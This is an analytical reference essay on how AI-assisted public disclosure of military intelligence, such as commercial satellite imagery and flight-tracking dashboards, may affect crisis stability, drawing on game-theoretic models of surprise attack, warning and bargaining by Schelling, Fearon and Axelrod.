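# AI-generated intelligence disclosure and the stability of military crises

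## Who publishes military intelligence, and what makes a crisis stable

On 27 February 2026 the Chinese company MizarVision, which uses artificial intelligence (AI) models to identify objects in satellite images, posted pictures of Ovda Air Base in southern Israel. The pictures showed 11 American F-22 fighters, according to Ynetnews' *New satellite images show US F-22 jets positioned on runway*. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran the next day. By the dates in NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*, that was eight days after the company posted its first large batch of such images.

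Any crisis between armed states now raises the question of whether posts of this sort make war more likely, make it less likely, or only affect its timing. In this case, Iran could have taken the pictures as a warning and moved its forces to safety, or as a reason to fire while the aircraft stood in the open. American and Israeli commanders, knowing that anyone could count the fighters, could have hurried, held back, or arranged what the pictures would show. Michigan Public (2026) reported one such arrangement, in which US warplanes were deliberately placed in southern Israel to distract Iran from preparations at a northern base.

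Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence drawn only from publicly or commercially available information. Disclosure means publishing intelligence for everyone to see, rather than withholding it or passing it to one party. In AI-generated disclosure, software does much of the finding, labelling, combining or writing.

### From sensor to publication

For the first decades of the space age, only the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph the ground from orbit. The American CORONA programme flew 145 missions between 1959 and 1972, and its first successful mission alone covered 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, according to *Responding to OSINT*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The two governments rarely released the pictures. Wilson (2021), in *More to See and More to Hide*, dates the end of their monopoly to April 1986, when news outlets broadcast images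 of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster from a US civilian satellite and a French commercial one.

Commercial satellites now carry two main kinds of sensor. Optical sensors are essentially cameras and need daylight and clear skies. Radar sensors bounce radio waves off the ground and work in any weather, day or night. How much either kind reveals depends on its revisit time, the interval between images of the same place. When India prepared its nuclear tests in 1998, American spy satellites passed over the site only every three days, and India reportedly kept its personnel out of view during the passes. By 2018 the company Planet had about 150 satellites and photographed the entire Earth daily. Wilson reports that its competitor Maxar was building a system that could revisit some places up to 40 times a day.

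Ships and aircraft also reveal their positions by radio. Ships broadcast theirs through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which helps owners follow a cargo and ports prepare for it, and aircraft use Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). Anyone can buy access to AIS data, and the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen, used it to find merchant ships in the Red Sea. They attacked roughly 50 ships between November 2023 and June 2024. A crew can switch the transponder off, but CSIS points out that merchant ships keep to efficient routes, so an attacker can often work out the rest of the voyage from the earlier track.

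The Ukrainian company Molfar searches social media for posts in which Russian soldiers reveal where they are, and uses these posts to track whole units.

A person or a machine must then find the objects in this material (detection) and decide what they are (identification). Newsrooms still use the older method, in which people do this work. The Reuters report *Satellite images show more aircraft at Saudi airbase used by US forces* (Cartier, Whalley and Laguna, 2026) compared three images of Prince Sultan Airbase, which showed 27 aircraft on 17 February, at least 43 on 21 February and 38 on 25 February. William Goodhind, an analyst named in the report, identified 13 refuelling tankers and six airborne radar planes in the 21 February image. The reporters asked the Pentagon for comment, got none, and published on 27 February. MizarVision's batch of the same day also showed tankers at the base.

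So software found the same kinds of facts that people could, but it increases the amount of material that gets examined. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the American government, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its Maven software helps locate objects faster, cover more images and steer analysts towards unusual activity. NGA is describing its own tool, but there was clearly a need for it, since military intelligence had long been collecting more video and imagery than it had people to examine. People also make mistakes when they interpret images. Florini and Dehqanzada (1999), in *No More Secrets*, recalled that news media had misread satellite images of Chernobyl in 1986 and of the Indian test site in 1998.

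Analysts used to combine sources by hand, checking whether a photograph, a shipping record and a press report agreed. World Monitor, a free public website, now combines more than 65 data providers and over 500 news feeds and scores the result with AI. Much of its military layer, though, runs on simple rules, which World Monitor's *Military Tracking* describes. The software identifies military aircraft by callsign and by the blocks of transponder codes that countries assign to them. It reports a "surge" when the number of aircraft in a region is well above the average for the past 48 hours. If tankers, airborne command planes and combat aircraft all pass thresholds set for the region, the site marks that region "STRIKE CAPABLE".

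The label describes what a force could do. A large air exercise would trigger it as easily as preparations for an attack, and the documentation lists exercises among the possible meanings of a surge. During an exercise, a reader who took the label as news of an impending strike would have a false alarm. World Monitor could also miss a real attack. Aircraft whose crews switch off their transponders before a raid disappear from the count, and World Monitor treats a count below half the usual level as a sign that forces are standing down. Governments combine richer data in secret. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the US military's Maven Smart System adds radar signals, drone imagery and electronic communications.

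The remaining steps are writing and release. At Reuters these took three bylined reporters, two writers and an editor, any of whom could have slowed or stopped the story. World Monitor offers its readers an AI-generated daily brief. It also publishes assessments of military posture based on data that a scheduled job refreshes, as its *Strategic Posture* explains, and nobody approves each update.

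### Four kinds of publisher

Governments once made nearly every disclosure decision (whether, when and how to publish a piece of intelligence). They still make these decisions for their own secrets, even when machines produce the reports. In June 2025 the NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, said that the agency was circulating reports produced without human involvement under the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* adds that the label indicates whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product, or both. The reports' readers include the president and military commanders, but not the public.

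Companies publish for commercial reasons. Some own satellites, while others, such as MizarVision, interpret data they obtain elsewhere. It can be hard to tell whether a company is acting on its own or for a state. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) that Beijing can benefit from such firms' work while disclaiming blame for it, even when they act at its direction. A rival government that sees a company's post therefore has to guess whether it is an advertisement or a message from the state.

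Volunteers and newsroom investigators form a third group. CNAS's *Boots on the Ground, Eyes in the Sky* (2022) found that journalists, think tanks and amateur sleuths used commercial images to document troop movements and battlefield losses during the first months of the war in Ukraine. Such investigators don't need their own satellites, and sometimes they don't need new images. *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026), published by the investigative group Bellingcat in November 2026, describes how much ordinary mapping platforms reveal about American bases in the Middle East. These investigators usually publish under their own names, and the risk to their reputations gives them a reason to check their work.

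The newest publishers are automated systems that release information without a person deciding each time. Elie Habib, who runs a music streaming company, built World Monitor with AI coding tools over one weekend in January 2026. He told Forster (2026), in *'God's view'*, an Agence France-Presse report, that writing the code by hand would have taken at least a year. The site had received 4.4 million visits by mid-March. Silverman (2026), in *I analyzed 38 "situation monitoring" dashboards*, tested how useful such sites are to journalists and researchers and concluded that many offer only the illusion of insight. A person still decides what these systems disclose, but only once, when choosing the data feeds and thresholds, and probably in calm conditions. Nobody reviews that decision when a threshold is crossed during a crisis.

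### Why publication differs from secret intelligence

Spy satellites photographed other countries for decades without much protest. Florini and Dehqanzada explain this with the example of India and Pakistan, which may have disliked American and Soviet observation but could ignore it as long as neither superpower showed either country pictures of the other. A country cannot ignore published images in this way, because they reach its rival, third parties and the publics of both sides at once.

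Saudi Arabia's position in February 2026 is an example. In January it had told Iran that it would not let anyone use its territory or airspace for an attack. Then Cartier and colleagues reported the tankers and radar planes gathering at a Saudi base. Their presence did not prove that Saudi Arabia would break its word, but the Saudi government now faced questions about whether it would, in front of Iran, Washington and its own citizens. It would not have faced them if Iran had photographed the aircraft and kept the image secret.

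Publication can also create common knowledge, which is something each side knows, knows the other knows, and so on. Suppose Russia privately gives Iran the position of an American ship. (The Philadelphia Inquirer cites earlier reporting that Russia did pass targeting information to Iran during the war.) The American captain may have no idea that Iran knows where the ship is. If the position appears on a popular website instead, the captain knows that Iran can see it, Iran knows that the captain knows, and both may act on that before anything else has changed. A line on one of dozens of dashboards is public but doesn't create common knowledge, because neither government can be sure that the other has read it.

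President Jimmy Carter said in 1978 that reconnaissance satellites had become "an important stabilizing factor in world affairs", and Wilson cites the remark as evidence that transparency can calm rivals. Carter was speaking of satellites that helped two governments check each other's compliance with arms control treaties, and those governments mostly kept the pictures to themselves. It is a separate question whether pictures also calm rivals when a company or a website shows them to everyone.

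### What makes a crisis stable

A crisis lies between peace and war. The opponents threaten, move forces and raise alert levels while their diplomats look for a way out. *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century* defines crisis stability as a state in which the parties have no incentive to preempt or escalate. Cold War experts used the term more narrowly, for a nuclear balance in which neither superpower gained by striking first. The same idea applies to conventional forces.

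If two states, A and B, each keep 100 bombers in rows on an open airfield, whichever attacks first can destroy 80 of the other's bombers on the ground. Both would prefer peace to any war, including one they started. But if war is coming anyway, each would much rather fight with 100 bombers against 20 than with 20 against 100. The first-strike advantage is how much better a side does by attacking first than by being attacked first. If both states instead keep their bombers in concrete shelters, a surprise attack destroys only five. Attacking first then gains almost nothing, and a government that hears an alarming rumour can wait until morning to respond. The shelters make the situation stable, even though both states want the same things as before.

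On the open airfields, fear alone can start the war. A preemptive attack is one that a state launches because it believes the other side is about to attack. A state that attacks to seize territory, or because it expects to be weaker in ten years, is not preempting. Even if B is planning nothing, A may attack because it thinks B is about to, or B may attack because it thinks A thinks so. In a paper for the RAND Corporation, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two perfectly rational players could reason themselves into war as each one's fear of what the other fears compounds.

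If a website now publishes a picture of crews loading bombs at B's airfield, A can use the warning to scatter its bombers, which shrinks B's advantage and makes the crisis safer. But A can also attack at once, since the picture shows where B's bombers are. B sees that the picture is public and must consider that A may attack at once, which gives B a reason to attack sooner than planned, or to attack when it had not planned to. This pressure comes from publication, since B would have had no reason to hurry if A's spies had taken the picture in secret. An equally public picture of an idle airfield would calm both sides.

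The balance between these effects depends a good deal on whether A can scatter its bombers faster than B can reach them, and on the size of the initial first-strike advantage, which bargaining theorists compare with the costs of war. It also depends on whether the picture is accurate. In a later book, Schelling (1980) listed false alarms among the ways a war could begin without anyone intending it. He thought the danger was greatest in a crisis, when each side has a reason to react quickly because the other may strike first. He also thought that a government that knows a crisis can get out of control may be slower to start one. A source of false alarms could therefore deter some crises while making the remaining ones more dangerous.

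### Five quantities that AI may change

AI can act on a crisis like the one between A and B through five quantities.

1. Publication delay is the time between the collection of an image or signal and its release to the public. Reuters took two days with its latest image of Prince Sultan Airbase. MizarVision's posts of 27 February included aircraft at the island base of Diego Garcia that same morning. A picture that is hours old can show an attacker where to aim; after a week it mostly shows that a build-up took place.

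2. Coverage is the share of military activity that published intelligence captures. Satellites and transponders set its upper limit. AI raises the part of the collected material that anyone examines, but it cannot recover an aircraft that sat in a hangar when the satellite passed.

3. The number of publishers has grown because one person can now build in a weekend what used to take a year. More publishers make it harder for any government to keep a movement quiet. They do not always provide more evidence: ten sites that draw on the same flight-tracking feed will repeat the same mistake, and a worried reader may count it as ten confirmations.

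4. The error rate covers false alarms and missed preparations, and a publisher who lowers a threshold to catch more real preparations will usually raise more false alarms as well. Language models can add errors of their own. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Forster that "the hallucination risk is real" when a model judges what an event means or what caused it. In the example of A and B, one false alarm on the open airfields could be enough.

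5. Who makes the disclosure decision determines whether anyone can hold a picture back for a day while diplomats talk. A government can do that, and so can an editor or a satellite company. A scheduled job will publish on time unless its owner has thought to build in a pause.

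## Models of surprise, warning and the incentive to strike first

Whether a published picture pushes a government towards attack depends on what that government would gain by striking first and lose by waiting. Game theorists have modelled this choice since the 1950s, mostly without considering commercial satellites. Researchers can use these models to separate the opposing effects of exposure and estimate roughly how large each must be to outweigh the others, although leaders in a crisis don't make decisions by solving equations.

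### The fear that makes striking first worthwhile

Schelling introduced the problem with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot for fear of being shot first.

Suppose two states, A and B, are in the same position, and each outcome has an invented score. If both wait, peace holds and each gets 10. A state that strikes while its rival waits gets 8, since even a successful war brings losses. If both strike, each gets 4. A state that waits while its rival strikes gets 0.

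| A's choice | A's score if B waits | A's score if B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 |
| Strike | 8 | 4 |

If A puts the chance of a strike by B at q, waiting is worth 10(1 − q) on average and striking is worth 8(1 − q) + 4q, so waiting is better as long as q is below 1/3. Under Schelling's general rule, A should wait while the odds of an attack are below the ratio of two losses, the loss from striking a rival that would not have attacked and the loss from waiting for one that does. Here those losses are 2 points (10 − 8) and 4 points (4 − 0), and odds of 2 to 4 are a probability of 1/3.

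Suppose A receives a warning in time to scatter its aircraft, so that it would keep 3 points even if B struck first. A's loss from wrongly waiting falls from 4 points to 1, and the threshold rises from 1/3 to 2/3. A can now tolerate twice the risk of attack before striking first, although neither state's goals have changed.

A public alarm can raise the threshold in this way, but it also raises q. Suppose A thought an attack 20% likely until a website published a picture of crews loading bombs at B's airfield, and now thinks it 50% likely. A should wait if it has time to scatter and attack if it doesn't. If the picture instead raises the estimate to 75%, A should attack even after scattering. A hasty dispersal that saves only 1 point puts the threshold at 40%, so A should still attack if its estimate is 50%.

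The same picture shows A where B's bombers are. If that raises the value of striking a waiting B from 8 to 9, and A has no time to scatter, the threshold for striking first drops to 20%, which is how likely A already thought an attack by B was before the picture was released.

B can work all this out too, but Schelling found that this doesn't start a spiral of fear between two calculating players. In his example, peace is worth 1, a strike on a waiting rival 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and waiting while the rival strikes −0.5. He then gave each side a known chance of attacking without good reason, through irrationality or by accident. With that chance at 20% on both sides, mutual restraint is worth 0.64 to each, against 0.40 for attacking, so both hold back. If the chance is 80% for one side, the other does better to attack first, and the unreliable side, knowing this, attacks as well.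 The tipping point in this example is 50%. Guessing what the other side guesses adds no danger below that point, and above it one side already has reason enough to attack.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) cites the political scientist Robert Powell for the same conclusion. Fearon considers it farfetched that two states would fail to settle on peace if coordination were their only problem.

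A record of harmless public alarms doesn't show that the next one will be harmless. In Schelling's model, the decision to attack doesn't become gradually more likely as fear grows, but changes abruptly at a tipping point. Fifty alarms may have no effect because both governments remain below that point, and another of the same strength may push one of them past it.

### Warning systems that alarm each other

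Fear compounds if people shoot out of nerves. When an armed householder meets an armed burglar, the householder's hand shakes, the burglar sees it and grows more nervous, and the householder sees that in turn. Schelling then showed that fear can compound even without nerves if warning systems make mistakes. Such a system may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse, and on a fixed budget a government can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly demand less evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to go to war over a false alarm. Its rival must allow for that, so it demands less evidence too. Depending on the numbers, this process either settles down or keeps escalating.

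Both sides would do better with less sensitive settings on their warning systems. If they were equally likely to attack on purpose, and valued peace above a successful surprise attack, they would do best to agree to have no warning systems. But neither can check the other's settings, because these include how long officers will wait to be sure. Better equipment doesn't always help either. Schelling pointed out that equipment that gives fewer false alarms at a given level of reliability can lead both governments to choose more sensitive settings, and they may end up with more false alarms than before.

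A monitoring website adds a warning system that both sides can read. Its owner may publish the thresholds, as World Monitor does, but general staffs still keep secret how they respond when the site marks a region red. If both staffs read the same feed, a harmless event flagged as a threat can alarm them both at once.

Schelling also described a case in which exposure helps everyone. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 1.2 and peace is worth 1. If every attack achieves surprise, both sides will attack, whatever they think of each other. If monitoring halves the chance of surprise, an attack on a waiting rival is worth only 0.6 on average, and both can wait as long as each puts the chance of an unprovoked attack below 40%. A state can therefore gain by making its own attacks harder to hide. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared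 vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. An outside publisher that watches both countries' airfields could, in principle, make both sides' attacks harder to hide without charging either country.

The 1955 American "open skies" proposal for mutual aerial inspection rested on this hope. By 1960 Schelling, writing about nuclear attack, thought the idea of searching photographs for troop concentrations was "simply obsolete", because missiles and hydrogen bombs had cut the useful warning to hours or minutes. But a conventional build-up of tankers and fighters can take weeks, so photographs are useful again for detecting one.

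The value of a warning depends on what a state can do with it. Schelling asked why a state that can respond only by being more alert wasn't more alert already. Some measures work for a short time. A government can keep more bombers in the air, put crews on duty around the clock or ground civilian flights so that radar operators see fewer aircraft. But fuel and pilots run out, and a patient attacker can wait for the planes to land. In the game above, A's score for absorbing a strike would then fall from 3 back to 0 and the threshold from 2/3 back to 1/3, while the fear that the picture created might be as strong as before. Schelling advised using the few days that such measures last for urgent negotiation, with proposals prepared beforehand.

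He also distinguished catching a guilty state from clearing an innocent one. An inspector who finds no sign of an attack has proved little, since the signs may be hidden. A government that isn't planning an attack, and knows its rival fears one, needs to show where its forces are. Published images could help if they cover enough of the force and appear soon enough.

### When no peaceful deal holds

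Schelling's thresholds concern a government that is unsure what its rival will do. Fearon considered two states that understand each other's motives perfectly and may still be unable to keep the peace. He compared them to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. With no sheriff to enforce promises, neither can rely on the other's word. Meeting every day for years doesn't help, because the victim of the first betrayal would be dead and unable to retaliate.

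Suppose that A and B divide something worth 1, of which A gets x and B gets the rest. If A attacks first, it wins everything with probability p_f and pays a cost c_A, so the attack is worth p_f − c_A. If B attacks first, A wins with a lower probability, p_s, and the attack is worth 1 − p_s − c_B to B. A keeps the peace only if x is at least p_f − c_A. B keeps it only if 1 − x is at least 1 − p_s − c_B, which means that x can be at most p_s + c_B. A division that satisfies both exists only if

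p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B.

The left side is the first-strike advantage, and the right side is the combined cost of the war. Three invented cases, each with a cost of 0.10 per side, show how exposure affects this comparison.

| Case | p_f | p_s | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Peaceful deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has warning | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | None |
| Both sides have warning | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
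| Only A's bases are exposed | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | None |

In the first case, both states still prefer some deals to war. If A would win 55% of wars in which both attacked at once, such a war would be worth 0.45 to A and 0.35 to B, and any x between 0.45 and 0.65 would leave both better off. These deals don't hold, because each state compares them with a war in which it strikes first, and the two states can't both strike first. Giving both sides warning solves the problem by making a surprise attack by either side less effective.

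When a website shows only A's bases, B can see A preparing, which lowers A's chance of winning with a first strike from 0.70 to 0.60. B can also aim better, which lowers A's chance of winning if B strikes first from 0.40 to 0.30. A is now weaker whoever starts the war, so B can ask for more. But the first-strike advantage is still 0.30, so there is still no deal both would keep.

One-sided exposure makes a crisis safer only if it weakens the exposed state's attack more than it strengthens the rival's. If the pictures lower A's probability of winning by 0.15 when it attacks and by 0.03 when it defends, the probabilities become 0.55 and 0.37, and a narrow range of possible deals opens between 0.45 and 0.47. If they reveal the positions of A's hangars but not its preparations, the probabilities could be 0.70 and 0.30, which is worse than publishing nothing.

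Exposing both sides does not guarantee safety. Precise coordinates for both countries' hangars, without news of what the crews are doing, might move the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.30. What an image shows probably matters more than how many countries it shows, because news of preparations mostly helps the defender, while a list of targets mostly helps whoever attacks first.

Schelling's real example of the second kind was a storm whose hurricane winds immobilised a very large part of the American B-36 bomber fleet, then the country's main means of nuclear retaliation. Knowing that the bombers can't fly today is more useful to an enemy than knowing that storms happen. He thought that both superpowers were better off without detailed knowledge of each other's temporary weaknesses, and he saw the same difficulty with missiles that are safe only while nobody can find them.

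Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often eliminate every possible deal. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had stayed at peace with the same military technology until that July, and they began to worry about the advantage only late in the crisis. He thought it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of possible deals, which makes other problems more likely to cause war. In 1914, for instance, a few costly signals of resolve were enough to commit both sides to war. He also thought that states more often fight because they fear decline than because they fear an imminent attack. On this view, a website that makes a first strike somewhat more attractive would do most of its harm in disputes that were already close to war.

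Factors that favour the attacker do not all have the same effect. If new technology makes wars more decisive, so that total victory and total defeat both become more likely, states that care mainly about survival may become more cautious. Published targeting data could conceivably have that effect, although a government with a brief chance to strike without being harmed in return would have less reason for caution.

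Powell (2006) later treated first-strike advantages as one case of a wider problem: large, rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to break down. A state faces such a shift when its secret deployment will be published online within hours.

### When to spend a surprise

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) asked when a government should use a means of surprise if doing so might reveal it. His examples include cracked codes, double agents, new weapons and sudden changes in routine. The government can use such a resource now or save it for a more important occasion that may never come.

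A dice game in his notes illustrates the choice. The results he lists fit a game in which a player who cashes in wins twice the number rolled, in dollars, while a player who waits pays the number rolled and rolls again. Always cashing in at once makes 7 dollars on average. Waiting for a three or better makes 8.25 dollars, the highest possible average, and holding out for a six loses 3 dollars. The best policy in Axelrod's model also uses a threshold, letting small occasions pass and using the surprise when the stakes are high enough.

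A rival that follows this policy will look predictable in minor disputes, because it is saving its surprises for a major one. Axelrod warned that leaders may therefore be most overconfident about their opponents just as the stakes grow large. He also argued that better observation may increase the potential for surprise and deception. For example, a state whose rival counts its aircraft every morning could set up a pattern that the rival comes to expect, and then break it. The American warplanes reportedly placed in southern Israel as a distraction could have served that purpose only if someone was watching them.

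Axelrod allowed for the risk that the owner of a resource would lose it before using it. If that risk is constant per year, the owner is more likely to lose the resource between occasions during a long peace, when occasions are rare, and so has more reason to use it when little is at stake. With daily satellite images, the owner faces this risk every day.

This example and its numbers were invented for this reference. A government has secretly prepared an attack. Surprise is worth 10 points to it, and each day of further diplomacy is worth 1, because the other side might give way. If the chance of exposure is 2% a day, waiting until tomorrow loses an expected 0.2 points of surprise and gains 1 point, so the government waits. After ten days it would still have an 82% chance of having kept its secret. If AI-labelled images raise the daily chance of exposure to 30%, waiting loses an expected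 3 points to gain 1, and the government does better by attacking today. Waiting and attacking are equally good when the daily chance of exposure is 10%.

Once the pictures are out and the defender has reacted, the 10 points are gone. The government then loses nothing by spending another day on diplomacy, and still gains 1 point. If the attack was worth making only with surprise, the government calls it off. So the government has a reason to rush an attack when it expects exposure, but no longer has that reason once the exposure has happened.

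The interval between the two is dangerous. If the defender needs two days to scatter its forces, half the value of surprise may remain after the first day. An attacker that waits until tomorrow then loses 5 points to gain 1, so it has more reason to hurry in the hours after publication than at any time before. The interval lasts longer if the defender has to evacuate a port than if it can move its aircraft in an afternoon.

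Publication delay also affects the timing of an attack. Suppose a satellite photographs the airfield this morning, and the attacker knows the company always publishes after three days. The attacker can negotiate for two days without risk from that image, and then it faces a deadline. If the company publishes irregularly, the attacker has no fixed deadline but is under pressure every day. If the delay is longer than the crisis, publication has little effect on when the attacker strikes.

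### What the simple models leave out

These calculations treat each government as one person with one set of preferences. Schelling himself showed that the result changes when a cabinet votes on whether to attack and its members tolerate different amounts of danger. Each rise in the apparent threat then adds votes for an attack. If chance also decides who turns up to vote, the probability of an attack rises smoothly with the apparent threat. The other side's cabinet responds in the same way, which brings back the spiral that two calculating individuals avoid.

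The models also treat disclosures as accurate. In the earlier case where both sides have warning, they could settle anywhere between 0.50 and 0.60. If A then believes, because of a mislabelled image, that B has withdrawn its air defences, it might raise its estimated chance of winning with a first strike to 0.75. A would now accept no less than 0.65, but B would concede no more than 0.60, so they could not settle even though neither had moved a launcher. The accuracy of such alarms therefore matters as much as their speed.

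Fearon's condition also takes the costs of war as known. With a first-strike advantage of 0.15, costs of 0.10 for each side leave room for a deal. If B's true cost is only 0.03, there is no room, and A may find this out only when B attacks. A can't rely on B to reveal its cost, because B has an incentive to exaggerate its willingness to fight.

Governments will not always correct a rival's misjudgment of its chances in a war by disclosing more, since disclosure can give away a planned surprise. In early 1904 Japan's chief of staff estimated that his country had an even chance of beating Russia if it attacked immediately, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. As Fearon points out, the Japanese could not explain how they planned to win without making it less likely that they would. An outside publisher doesn't face that trade-off and may reveal what both governments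 would have kept secret.

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström 2019, published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2020) presents a model in which neither side knows what it would cost the other to make a challenge. Each side may claim more of a disputed territory. If only one does, the other concedes or fights, and the challenger may have a first-mover advantage in the fight. If both do, they fight and neither has that advantage. A larger first-mover advantage makes conflict more likely, as Fearon's reasoning would suggest. But a higher cost of war can also make conflict more likely, because each side expects the other to give way, whereas in Fearon's inequality higher costs can only favour peace.

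Their model also suggests why the same alarm could have opposite effects in different disputes. When the losses from war are fairly small and the first-mover advantage is large, each side grows more aggressive the more aggression it expects. In other conditions, it grows more inclined to back down, as in a game of chicken. Baliga and Sjöström had shown earlier that a hawkish third party can start a conflict with messages that spread fear, but only in disputes of the first type. In a game of chicken, a dovish third party can make a difference by persuading one side to yield. A website that announces an imminent attack could thus provoke war in one dispute and retreat in another. In their model, however, a player who makes no challenge can always avoid war by conceding. This matters for surprise attack, because Baliga and Sjöström note that if the players feared an attack that led straight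 to war, fear could breed aggression even when the losses from war were very large, provided that the first-mover advantage was also large.

The two sides may also understand their situation differently. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, found that weapons reliably deter when both sides have complete information. When their assessments differ, more weapons can make peace easier or harder to sustain, and unequal strength can help sustain it. An accurate image that both governments see and interpret alike would presumably bring their assessments together, but conflicting dashboards could make them differ more.

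More recent papers model the leaks and the spying directly. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), players send each other costly signals, and leaks make some of these signals common knowledge. If peace follows the first leak, players trust later signals and stay at peace permanently. If conflict follows, they dismiss every later signal as empty or manipulative and fight permanently. Both outcomes are possible in the same game, so the model can't predict which one a given leak will bring. The outcomes are permanent because the public record in the model never fades, whereas real governments get replaced and sometimes forget. The model still raises the possibility, which studies of a single crisis would miss, that a leak in one crisis could make the next one harder to calm.

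*Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024) models players who read each other's plans, with some error, and keep revising their own. In the basic version, they act only when both are ready. If one player can force the moment of action, it acts when the other's plan leaves it at a disadvantage, and it wins more than half the time. The chance of a battle in each round also rises. Two states with equal access to satellite images could therefore benefit very unequally if only one has forces that can move at an hour's notice.

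Nearly all of this work has two players. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike and found that ten assume a known set of players. He then asked how well their advice holds up if someone unseen might intervene. In one example, a player faces a known aggressor over three rounds. If nobody else is there, the player can expect to survive 2.63 rounds by striking first and 1.91 by doing nothing. If the chance that an outsider acts is 44.5% or less, striking is still better whatever the player believes outsiders would do. Above that, some beliefs favour holding back, such as the belief that a hidden power will protect a player who waits and attack one who strikes. The limit falls to 39.8% over six rounds and to 3.9% over two hundred.

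Dam assumes nothing about the outsiders, which makes firm advice as hard as possible to justify. Real governments usually know which other states have forces nearby, but they know less about what those states will do once they have all seen the same pictures. A government that strikes first because of a published image has to consider how everyone else who saw it might respond.

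## Arguments about publicity, bargaining and saving face

Most of these models leave out the people real leaders answer to, such as voters, legislators, generals and allies. Once a picture is public, leaders must consider how a response will look to these people as well as what it will achieve. Scholars disagree about whether this makes crises calmer, and they have mostly studied disclosures that a government chose to make about an opponent. A monitoring website publishes continuously about both sides without consulting either, and only some of the arguments still hold in that case.

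### Why openness might keep the peace

The idea that openness prevents war is old. Fluck and McCarthy (2016) write in *The Concept of Transparency in International Relations* that Jeremy Bentham thought public scrutiny could restrain Europe's warlike foreign ministries. They find the same assumption in a 2010 speech by Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, who called unequal access to information a leading cause of conflict between states.

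One reason to believe this is that states misjudge their strength. Suppose two states each think they have a 70% chance of winning a war, and each expects losses from fighting worth a tenth of what is at stake. Each will insist on at least 60% of what is at stake, so no division satisfies both. If both see the same pictures and conclude that their chances are even, any division that gives each side between 40% and 60% is better for both than war.

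Brown (1994), in *International Peace Through the Free Market*, applied this reasoning to Cuba. He thought Soviet leaders might not have sent missiles there in 1962, or might have backed down sooner, if they had known how far ahead the United States was in nuclear arms. But a government that learns it is behind may try to catch up instead of giving way, and missiles in Cuba would have been a quick way to do that.

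Openness can also reassure. Debs and Monteiro found that a state will fight to stop a rival from arming only if it can't see whether the rival is doing so (summarised in Coe and Vaynman, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, 2019). If it could see, the threat of certain punishment would deter the rival from arming.

The effect on bluffing is less clear. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army costs money whatever happens next and improves the chance of winning, so it is more convincing than a speech. Pictures let a rival check whether a government that threatens force has mobilised. Yet even in his model, a government can bluff by mobilising when it doesn't intend to fight. Post and Sechser, in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, describe a dispute over why visible mobilisation works. Some theorists think it works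 because leaders would be embarrassed to retreat afterwards, and others because it shifts the balance of power. If embarrassment matters, a website that publicises a precautionary deployment may commit a leader who wanted to be able to reverse it quietly.

Governments rarely publicise evidence that their rivals are behaving peacefully. An automated feed that covers both sides has an advantage here, because it can show a quiet airfield as readily as a busy one. People may not notice the quiet airfield, though, because these sites highlight surges in activity.

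### Secrets that rivals keep together

During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots in the air for two years. American officials knew this and worked to keep it secret too, according to *Book Review* (Arbitter, 2020), an article in Small Wars Journal. *Secret Wars* (Carson, 2018) explains this shared secrecy as a way for both governments to limit a war that neither wanted to expand. If the American public had learned of the Soviet pilots, hawks could have demanded retaliation against the Soviet Union itself. War on the Rocks (2019) quotes Carson as saying that secrecy appeals to democratic leaders who want "to insulate themselves from hawkish reactions".

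A state that hides its intervention also gives up the chance to boast about it, and H-Diplo | ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* notes that other governments can take this as a sign that the intervention will stay limited. Rivals can reach this understanding without discussing it. Carson calls it collusion, but according to Lawfare he mostly means tacit cooperation. His cases run from the Spanish Civil War through Vietnam and Afghanistan to Iranian support for militias in Iraq.

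These cases show that governments knew about each other's operations and kept quiet. The operations mostly weren't exposed at the time, so the cases can't establish that exposure would have widened the wars. Survey experiments can test more directly whether publics would have demanded escalation.

The arrangement depends on both governments controlling the information, but a satellite company is not party to it. Continuous publication would therefore make some secret interventions much harder to contain, particularly those that need airstrips, depots or convoys. Governments could still contain others, because a satellite can photograph a fighter jet but can't identify its pilot's nationality. Governments can also refuse to confirm what everyone suspects, and some of the covert wars that Carson describes were open secrets. A president can probably ignore an entry on a dashboard more easily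 than an accusation from the rival's president, especially if the dashboard is often wrong.

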